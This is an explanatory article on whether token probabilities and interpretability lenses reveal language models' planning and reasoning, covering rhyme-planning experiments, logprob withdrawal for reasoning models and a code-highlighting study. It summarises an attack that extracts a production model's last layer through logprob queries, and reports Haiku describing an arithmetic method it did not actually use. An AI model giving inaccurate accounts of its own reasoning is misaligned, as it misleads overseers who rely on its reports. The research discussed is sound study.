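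A model could produce this line in two ways, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation and planning. An improvising model finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. A planning model represents the last word in advance and chooses the earlier words to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

### Writing towards "rabbit"

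Most single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Haiku's network. It is built from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. The team then traced which features had raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

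The earlier steps took place at the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku wrote "His". Features active at the word "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

The substitute network only suggests how Haiku might work, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea by changing the activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line lost "like" as well as "rabbit", so the change affected its middle as well as its end. This fits their finding, from tracing the word "like", that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons.

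They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "green" or "rabbit" made Haiku end the line with that word in 70% of cases. A line about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they print ends in "hare" after they added "rabbit", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

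Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the substitute network lacked the right features or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Across all the tasks they tried, their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and they published the successes. The substitute network is an imperfect copy of Haiku, and it uses Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them. The interventions are stronger evidence than the tracing, because the change from "rabbit" to "habit" happened in the real model. But as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?*, nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the result, because Haiku is proprietary.

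### The list at the start of the line

A user who opened the alternatives list at the start of the second line would see "His" and other words that can begin a line, perhaps "But" or "The". The "rabbit" features were already active at that point, but "rabbit" would be far down the ranking because hardly any line starts with it. A longer list wouldn't solve this, because the list ranks candidates for the next word and "rabbit" was planned as the seventh.

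Resampling the whole line would show how often it ends in "rabbit", but not whether the model planned that ending. Suppose two programs continue the text "His hunger was". Program A first draws and stores the final word, which is "rabbit" with probability 0.60 or "habit" with 0.40. If it stored "rabbit", it writes "like" next with probability 0.90 or "a" with 0.10. If it stored "habit", these probabilities are reversed. Program B produces the same lines equally often but stores nothing. It writes "like" with probability 0.58 or "a" with 0.42, and draws the final word only when it reaches that position. The probability of "rabbit" is then about 0.93 after "like" and 0.14 after "a".

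| Next word | Final word | Program A (plans) | Program B (improvises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| like | rabbit | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.58 × 0.93 = 0.54 |
| like | habit | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.58 × 0.07 = 0.04 |
| a | rabbit | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.42 × 0.14 = 0.06 |
| a | habit | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.42 × 0.86 = 0.36 |

Programs A and B are equally likely to write any given line, so their alternatives lists and resampled frequencies are the same. To tell them apart, someone has to change their internal state. Changing A's stored word from "rabbit" to "habit" lowers the chance of "like" from 0.90 to 0.10, whereas B has no stored word to change. Suppressing the "rabbit" features in Haiku was a test of this kind, although Haiku, unlike program A, has features for both endings active at once.

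An alternatives list can therefore rule out some explanations, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is correct. If "like" has a probability of 58%, the model does not always compare hunger to an animal. But many different mechanisms could produce that same probability, along with the others on the list.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a result ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. Yet when they traced the answer in that longer conversation, Lindsey and colleagues found the same features as before.

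The alternatives list after "36+59=" would have 95 at the top whichever of the two procedures the model used. Even a wrong runner-up might not show which one it was, because forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so does getting the last digit right but misjudging the size by ten.

Here too, interventions provide better evidence. The last-digit feature is also active in some journal citations, where the year of publication depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. In one citation, Haiku predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction became 1998.

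An alternatives list can show output probabilities accurately without explaining what caused them. Its probabilities are correct whether or not Haiku carries the 1, and it contains no false statement about the procedure, unlike Haiku's own account of the sum. A writer looking for another word for "starving" doesn't need to know the cause. This is a good defence of a display labelled "probable next words". It doesn't support Google's promise that logprobs give insight into "the model's reasoning", and an auditor who has to find out why a model gave an answer needs other evidence.

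### A ranked list at every layer

Researchers can also produce a list of tokens from inside the network. The simplest method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the scoring step that normally follows the last layer and applies it to the numbers at an earlier one:

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and W_U is the matrix that the model uses to score its vocabulary. (A rescaling step usually comes first.) The result is an alternatives list for each layer, which can show a candidate gaining or losing ground. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The next token should be C, which might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer.

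The logit lens can give wrong results for earlier layers, which may store information in a different format. Suppose W_U reads the first of two numbers as the score for "hot" and the second as the score for "cold". If a middle layer stores them in the opposite order, a state that favours "hot" by 2 to 1 is stored as (1, 2), and the logit lens ranks "cold" first.

The tuned lens, presented in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), learns a correction for each layer:

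logits_ℓ = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the example, A_ℓ would learn to swap the two numbers. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), readings from the middle layers had an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned correction.

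But a lens trained to match the final output may show the answer too early. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must work out that the animal is a spider before it can write 8. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on problems with such unspoken steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The cruder logit lens is more useful on these problems. *iLens* (2026), which compares several ways of reading out intermediate concepts, leaves out the tuned lens partly for this reason.

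The two lenses can also give very different lists for the same layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, the tuned lens mostly ranked common tokens first and the logit lens mostly ranked rarer ones first. The paper suggests that the logit lens does this because the vocabulary contains far more rare tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) adds that the text used to fit a lens can influence which tokens it shows, so a list of English words from a middle layer doesn't prove that the model is computing in English. A user who saw "cold" in an early layer and "hot" in the output might mistake an effect of the lens for a change in the model's prediction.

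### A lens that can show the rhyme

The Anthropic paper also introduces the Jacobian lens, which is better suited to finding plans. It measures how a small change at one layer affects the network's final layer, both at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. Applying W_U to J_ℓ h_ℓ gives a ranked list of tokens that the model is disposed to write now or later.

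Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night," and continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". A ranked list of tokens can therefore reveal a planned rhyme if it comes from the right place in the network. The lens may be worse at revealing distant plans. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses it mathematically and finds that much of its readout concerns the near future.

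A word that appears in the lens may also have no effect on what the model is doing. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether its task was to name the language or to continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the network made the model name the wrong language in the first task, but in the second it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

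The lens can also miss information that the model seems to use. When the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. The counts did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. The lens can also only show concepts that have a single-token name. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains such methods to non-experts, similarly warns that later layers may overwrite the logit lens's top token, and that information the model relies on may never rank highly.

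### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation has to cause the model to write a particular word later (forward planning), and it has to make the model choose earlier words that suit that word (backward planning). It isn't enough that researchers can predict the later word from the model's activations, since they could also predict the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which doesn't plan.

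Researchers found short-range planning in Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that made it more likely to write "an". It wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The alternatives list partly reveals this plan, because a high probability for "an" suggests a noun that begins with a vowel sound, but it can't show whether that noun is "accountant" or "auditor".

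Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models then used a new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

Maar and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They took the average difference between the activations for two rhymes and added it to the model's activations at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme and often the words before it. In one case, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. It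 produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, which they take as evidence that the earlier words were already leading to it.

Neither test fully separates planning from improvisation. In the first, most models responded strongly only when the change was at the last word of the first line, which is much like changing that word in the prompt. A model that retrieves the sound of that word whenever it needs a rhyme would respond the same way, without having chosen an ending in advance. In the second, a model that improvises and ends its line as soon as a rhyming word fits would also beat chance, because its lines stop at places that suit the rhyme.

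Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested, a simple formula could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line, so the information at the newline was readable but had almost no effect. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, and its uncertainty range is 48% to 78%, which is still far from zero.

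In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran an experiment similar to the Haiku one on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a rhyme word's feature at the newline made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't make the line rhyme with it. An alternatives list would have shown this change clearly, because it affected the next token. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem with another rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin sees this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not a refutation of it.

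These experiments are evidence that some language models plan at the newline, but not that all do. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Calling planning "universal" is defensible only if planning includes carrying the required sound forward from the first line, which is a much weaker claim than the one about Haiku.

### Plans and forks in the same line

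The poem result is compatible with the suggestion by Bigelow and colleagues that a model may settle on its answer while writing, though the two seem to conflict. Program A, for example, always plans its ending, but an observer who sees only its text would give "rabbit" a 60% chance before the next word, then 93% if that word is "like" or 14% if it is "a". The next word looks like a fork to the observer even though the program has already chosen the ending.

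In Haiku, the plan may not be settled when the line begins. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, so under random sampling a word in the middle of the line could favour one ending over the other. There would be a conflict only if a plan always fixed the outcome before writing began, which the poem experiment doesn't show, or if the network represented nothing about the outcome until the fork, which the probe from Zur and colleagues is evidence against.

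The two results also come from different tasks. The first line of a couplet limits which words can end the second, so the model has a rough target early on. The answer to a maths problem may depend on steps the model has not yet carried out, so it can plan less in advance. Researchers could study both effects together by resampling a couplet after each word while recording which planned-word features are active. If the planned word changed from "rabbit" to "habit" only after the sampler had drawn "a", the model would be revising its plan to fit a randomly sampled word.

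## Reasoning models: providers stop returning the alternatives

Looking inside a network requires its weights, but for years anyone could get a list of alternatives from a closed model because its provider returned logprobs on request. Providers no longer do this for many of their newest closed models. The change began with reasoning models, whose traces are usually hidden from the user.

### OpenAI: only with reasoning switched off

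OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the guide to a model released in December 2025, allows logprobs only when the developer sets the model's reasoning effort to "none". Requests for logprobs fail at any other setting, and they fail at every setting with the original GPT-5 models. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logprobs as unsupported for reasoning models in August 2025. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, no reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview, OpenAI's first.

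The same rule applies to GPT-6. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for logprobs unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in some GPT-6 models, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two have no setting that permits logprobs. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2.

Even with reasoning switched off, a provider may not return a list of alternatives. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from 2026, one user got five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user requested more than one. GPT-5.4 later accepted another user's request for twenty, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The first user could always get the chosen token's logprob alone, though the person who started the thread had repeatedly received errors for that request on GPT-5.2.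 With only the chosen token's logprob, a tool could still colour the words as LLMbench does, but the panel that opens when someone clicks a word would be empty.

### Google: from "unlock" to "no longer returned"

When Google announced logprobs for Gemini in July 2025, Dong wrote, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." The main example asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the restaurant review "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral.

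| Label | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% |

The example shows that a program can read how strongly a model favours one label. Dong suggests sending a text to a human reviewer when the top two logprobs are close, or accepting a label only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. Both uses are sensible if someone has compared the probabilities with known answers. But the probabilities reveal very little about reasoning, because a model that called every review containing "not sure" neutral could produce the same three figures as one that weighed the whole sentence.

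Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before it answers, and by default the model determines whether a question needs it. Dong's code doesn't turn this off, so the 97.9% may be the probability of "Neutral" after a reasoning trace that the list leaves out.

Developers never had reliable access to these figures. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, an earlier thread on Google's forum, a user reached the daily limit after three requests. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash began rejecting requests for logprobs around October 24, apparently in 2025. One of them could still get logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. In early 2026, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs on Vertex AI and then suddenly stopped.

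That summer, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, called the behavior "WAI" ("working as intended") and added that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

Changes to Google's documentation fit that answer. In May 2025, Google's *Content generation parameters* had a section on log probabilities. In August 2026, the Japanese edition, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, had none. Its introduction to the advanced settings still offered detailed information about tokens, but the only setting listed below it was the random seed.

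Google's documentation leaves unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google doesn't mention them in its December 2026 migration guide, but it does tell developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k settings, requests for several answers at once, and "prefilled" turns, in which the developer writes the beginning of the model's reply. Previewing an alternative depends on prefilling, because the model has to continue its own answer from the word the user chose. A tool could instead paste the edited text into a new question and ask for a continuation, but Gemini would then be continuing quoted text rather than its own answer. Tools can still resample whole answers, one request at a time.

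Providers are also withdrawing the older models that returned logprobs. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026 (Google, 2026), less than two months after Berry used it for the Calvino example. Since September 18, the Gemini API has offered Gemini 2.5 only to developers who had already used it.

Anthropic's API for Claude had no option for returning logprobs in 2025, so there was nothing to withdraw.

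| Models | Are logprobs available? | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 models | No | OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | With reasoning off | OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | With reasoning off | OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 | On and off | Users' reports, 2025 and 2026 |
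| Gemini 3 series | No | Forum reply, summer 2026 |
| Gemini 4 | Not stated | Google's migration guide, December 2026 |
| Claude | No | Anthropic's API, 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Yes, if the software running them returns logprobs | See below |

### What token probabilities give away

Logprobs can reveal information about a model's weights, which is a known security reason to withhold them. In the soup example, suppose the network passes a single number, h, to its last step, which multiplies h by 2 to score "hot", by 1 to score "cold" and by 0 to score "green". With h = 1, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as before. Logprobs preserve the distances between logits, so an outsider sees "hot" 2 above "green" and "cold" 1 above it. For another text, h might be 1.5 and the distances 3 and 1.5. If one distance is twice the other for every text, the outsider can infer that a single number determines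 all the scores and learn the ratio between two of the model's weights.

Real models pass thousands of numbers to the last layer, but their vocabularies are larger still, so the scores still follow a pattern that an outsider can work out from enough queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked it out for commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The APIs listed only a few top tokens, but a separate setting let developers raise any token's logit enough to put it on the list. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown change of coordinates, and found how many numbers GPT-3.5 passes to its last layer. The attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of it.

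*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports the same weakness. It also notes that the pattern in the scores is specific to each model, so customers could use it to detect that a provider had quietly replaced one model with another. A provider that withholds logprobs prevents both the attack and this check.

So providers have a documented reason to restrict logprobs in general, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's current rule very well. If GPT-6 Luna uses the same weights with and without reasoning, logprobs expose the same last layer at either setting, and refusing them at only one would do little to protect it.

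The rule makes more sense as a way to protect the reasoning. OpenAI hides the full traces of its reasoning models, and when it introduced o1 in 2024, it named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Logprobs for the trace would reveal the hidden words, and even logprobs for the answer alone, which would not reveal them, might give a competitor more information for training an imitation. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI states the rule in its guides without giving a reason. The user who traced the restriction back to o1-preview guessed instead that OpenAI was already running a separate calculation to hide special tokens from the list, and probably dropped the feature for that reason.

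The only motive stated on Google's forum for leaving out logprobs concerns an API rather than a model. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why the newer of Google's two interfaces had no logprobs. The reply was that Google had simplified it by removing "candidates", so that developers would get one best answer directly. The older interface stores logprobs inside a candidate, so removing candidates also removed the place for logprobs. But a single answer can have logprobs too, and simplification doesn't explain why Google didn't put them elsewhere.

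### When 60/40 becomes 99/1

Even if every provider restored logprobs tomorrow, the list beside a reasoning model's answer would show less than it did for earlier models. The probability of an answer token is conditional on everything before it, including the trace. For a yes-or-no question,

P(Yes) = Σ_r P(r) × P(Yes | r)

where r runs over all the traces the model might write for that question.

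Suppose a model reads a contract and says whether a clause is enforceable. About 60.2% of its traces end up favouring "Yes", and after these it writes "Yes" with a probability of 0.99. The other 39.8% favour "No", and after these the probability of "Yes" is 0.01. The total is

0.602 × 0.99 + 0.398 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

Before the reasoning starts, the split between "Yes" and "No" is 60/40. A user who gets "Yes" and clicks on it will nearly always see 99% for "Yes", and another who gets "No" will usually see 99% for "No". Both lists are correct, but neither user can tell that the other answer was common. Entropy falls from 0.97 bits before the reasoning to 0.08 bits after it, so the model resolves more than 90% of the uncertainty in text the user can't see. Bigelow and colleagues found the same effect in visible text, where GPT-3.5 was almost certain of the answer "Mia Sara" once it had written about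 her.

A high figure after reasoning can also be justified. Suppose the model would be split 60/40 if it had to answer immediately, but while reasoning it usually finds a sentence in the contract that settles the matter. If 99% of traces then favour "Yes", the model gives that answer in about 98% of complete runs.

| What the reasoning does | "Yes" when answering immediately | "Yes" over many complete runs | "Yes" in the list after a trace favouring it |
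|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the decisive sentence | 60% | 98% | 99% |
| Settles on a side more or less by chance | 60% | 60% | 99% |

The final list is the same in both rows. Switching reasoning off to obtain logprobs doesn't help either, because the resulting figure, shown in the second column, is also the same in both rows. That figure describes how the model answers without reasoning, but the user wants to understand an answer the model produced with reasoning.

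Only repeated runs can distinguish the two cases, and they don't require logprobs. With 100 runs, the standard error of a 60% share is about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 60% from 98%. But repeated runs cost more than logprobs, which would come with a single answer. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so if each run takes 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning, 100 runs cost $10. Ten runs would cost $1 and would usually reveal a 60/40 split, since all ten would agree less than 1% of the time (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

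Even so, agreement between runs wouldn't show that the answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

### Alternatives in a summary

Some providers show a summary of the trace instead of the trace. OpenAI, for example, introduced concise reasoning summaries with GPT-5.2. A summary also has alternatives at every position, but they are different ways to describe reasoning that has already happened.

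Suppose that at one point in a maths problem, the model is equally likely to test whether a number is divisible by 3 or by 7, and the sampler draws 7. The summariser later writes "The model checks whether the number is divisible by 7." It might give the final "7" a probability of 0.99, because the trace it is summarising mentions 7. Earlier in the sentence, it might have given "checks" and "tests" equal probability.

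A display that coloured the summary by probability would mark the verb as uncertain and the digit as nearly certain. In the reasoning, the digit was the evenly balanced choice, and the verb may not have appeared. Replacing "7" with "3" in the summary and generating a preview would change the summary's account of the reasoning, but it wouldn't make the model carry out the other test. That would require generating again from the point in the trace just before the sampler drew the 7.

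### What open weights still allow

People who run an open-weight reasoning model themselves can read the trace, list the alternatives at any token in it, substitute one and have the model continue to a new answer. In the contract example, they could resample from successive points in the trace to find where the chance of "Yes" rose from 60% to 99%, then read what the model wrote there. OpenAI has released such models too. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists gpt-oss-safeguard, two reasoning models from October 2025 whose weights anyone can download.

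How much a user sees depends on the software. *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, describes how the company's server program returns the logprob of each token the model writes and, on request, a chosen number of alternatives. Another option adds logprobs for the prompt's tokens, so a user can score a finished text written by a person or another model. The program doesn't normally return scores for the full vocabulary, but anyone with the weights can compute them with other software. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still leave all of this out of its API.

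However, an open-weight model is a poor substitute for a closed one. A user could paste GPT-6 Astra's answer about the contract into an open-weight model and get a full list of alternatives for every word, but that model would score the answer without Astra's hidden trace. If Astra answered "No" because of an exception on the last page that it noted in the trace, the open-weight model might give "No" a probability of only 40%. The answer would then look doubtful to the user, although Astra itself might have given "No" 99% after its reasoning.

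## Thirty programmers: highlighting improbable words in generated code

Missing logprobs matter only if users can do something useful with them. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023; journal version 2025) with programmers, who can check generated code by running it. OpenAI's Playground already coloured improbable tokens, but the researchers knew of no experiment on whether this helped anyone.

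Thirty employees of a large US technology company each had to get three short, faulty Python programs working. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, had written the programs in 2022 as answers to easy exercises from LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews. Participants had ten minutes for each program and could run a set of tests at any time.

Each participant worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and once with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change. The pairing of programs and conditions was random. For the third condition, nine other programmers had corrected the same programs, six people per program, and the tool highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed or removed it. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this second method an edit model. They chose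 0.694, which is almost the same as LLMbench's cut-off, so that both methods would highlight about the same number of characters across the three programs (205 and 203).

### Where the highlights fell

| Exercise | Errors in the program | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number: are 2, 3 and 5 the only prime factors? | Syntax that is not Python, wrong function name, needless code | "def" and other tokens, but not the invalid "end" or the function name | The invalid syntax, the name and the needless code |
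| Base 7: convert a number to base 7 | An extra "0" in every result | "class", "if", "else", "return" | The "0" |
| Most Common Word: find it, ignoring banned words | "List" used without importing it, "fromkeys" used wrongly | A comment, a correct list and "fromkeys" | "List" and "fromkeys" |

The probability highlights covered one of the two errors in the last program but not the most obvious errors in the first. They also covered several new variable names, which have low probabilities because many names would work equally well.

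The first program shows why invalid syntax can be probable. It appears to be written in Ruby, a language in which "end" closes a block of code. Once Codex had started writing Ruby, "end" was probable because it fitted the preceding code, even though the person wanted Python.

The highlight on "def" may have been more useful than it seemed. Codex had begun its Base 7 answer with "class". If "class" was also a probable alternative to "def" here, choosing it might have led to a Python program, which would make "def" a forking token. Participants could not check this because the tool highlighted tokens without listing alternatives.

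### Time, tests and ratings

| Measure | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Reached the 10-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Participants who ranked the tool first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

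Participants were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). These averages are hard to interpret because of the time limit. If the 70% of people who didn't finish early without highlights are counted as taking 10 minutes, the other 30% must have taken about 7.6 minutes on average for the overall average to be 9.28. With edit highlights, the same calculation gives about 7.5 minutes for those who finished early. Edit highlights therefore seem to have helped more people finish, without making the finishers much faster.

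The differences in tests passed were not significant either. If most people passed all the tests or none, the standard error of the gap between two conditions is about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the 8.3-point gap between 38.3% and 30.0%. So the study doesn't show that probability highlights make programmers less accurate, and it can't rule out a small benefit. A large benefit looks unlikely, since probability highlights had the lowest pass rate in all three exercises.

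Even the edit highlights scored just under the midpoint of the usefulness scale. Participants said the highlights pointed them to the right place but didn't show whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line. The rankings are weaker evidence because participants partly judged the program they received. One ranked the probability tool first "because it gave me Python code that worked".

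The comparison also has a flaw that favours the edit highlights. The two methods highlighted equal amounts of text in total, but not in each program. Most of the edit highlights were in Ugly Number, so a participant who had them for Base 7 saw only one, while the probability highlights were spread over all three programs. One participant remembered a probability highlight on every second or third line and ignored them all as "noise". Some of the difference in ratings may come from the number of highlights rather than the method for choosing them.

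### The same tokens with and without highlights

Vasconcelos and colleagues also counted how many of Codex's tokens "survived", meaning that the participant didn't change them, remove them or comment them out. With probability highlights, 73.9% of the highlighted tokens survived, compared with 80.9% of the others. Programmers might have changed the highlighted tokens anyway, so a better way to test whether the highlights drew attention to tokens that needed changing is to compare how often the same tokens survived with and without highlights.

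| Tokens | Survival with highlights | Survival of the same tokens without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.694 | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Changed by at least four of six programmers | 35.3% | 53.5% |

The probability highlights lowered token survival by only 2.9 percentage points, while the edit highlights lowered it by 18.2. Programmers evidently don't change a token just because a tool has coloured it. They mostly left the improbable tokens unchanged, whether they looked at them or ignored them.

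The 53.5% is also a reason for caution about the edit model. At most two of the first six programmers had kept any given one of these tokens, yet the new participants kept more than half of them when working without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the difference to the small first group and the time limit. With only six people, some tokens will be edited by four of them partly by chance, and a second group will then edit those tokens less often.

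A more basic limit is that the edit model was based on six people's corrections to the same programs it highlighted, so its highlights were close to an answer key. The experiment shows that programmers can use good highlights, but not that a tool can produce them. A real tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody has corrected yet.

### What the programmers wanted instead

After the exercises, participants discussed pictures of other designs. One picture showed a list of alternative tokens that opened when the user hovered over a highlight, much like the panel in LLMbench. Participants found this unhelpful because a wrong token is usually easy to fix once you know where it is. One said that typing a missing colon was faster than opening a list and selecting it. Participants thought alternatives for a whole line or block would be more useful.

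This is a serious objection to using the alternatives list for fixing code, though the participants were reacting to a picture of the list and had not tried it while stuck on a bug. The objection matters less to a reader like Berry, who wants to know what else the text could have said.

Almost all the programmers disliked seeing exact percentages, which LLMbench and *LLM-FACETS* provide. A single score for the whole program was also unpopular, because it didn't help people find the error. Some liked darker and lighter shades, and many wanted the tool to explain why a token was uncertain.

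Several participants took unhighlighted code to be correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." In Base 7, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still lacked code for one special case. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted the program without that code, as did three of the ten with probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. The three with edit highlights submitted after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 minutes for the three with probability highlights and 7.53 for the two with none. That would fit overreliance on the edit highlights, but eight people are too few to tell.

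Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found a similar pattern with written comments. They had 29 developers review programs, some of whom started from a ChatGPT review. These reviewers looked mostly at the places ChatGPT had mentioned. They reported more minor problems than those who started without a review, but they did not report a larger number of serious problems or save time. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, uses the edit highlights as an example and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

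Highlights can't mark missing code, so Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest notes in the margin where something may be missing. An alternatives list could sometimes help too. Suppose a program needs a check at the start, but Codex wrote "result" there after giving "if" a probability of 40%. The list at "result" would include "if", which could have begun the missing check. If the model gave "if" almost no probability, the list would give no sign of the missing check.

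### Newer models and unseen code

Current models would rarely make errors like these in such easy exercises, and no direct replication with a newer coding tool seems to exist, but later studies test parts of the argument. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) measured how well several signals predict which tokens need changing. They collected programs written by GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then had stronger models make the smallest repair that passed all the tests. This avoids a weakness of learning from people's edits, which miss errors people overlook.

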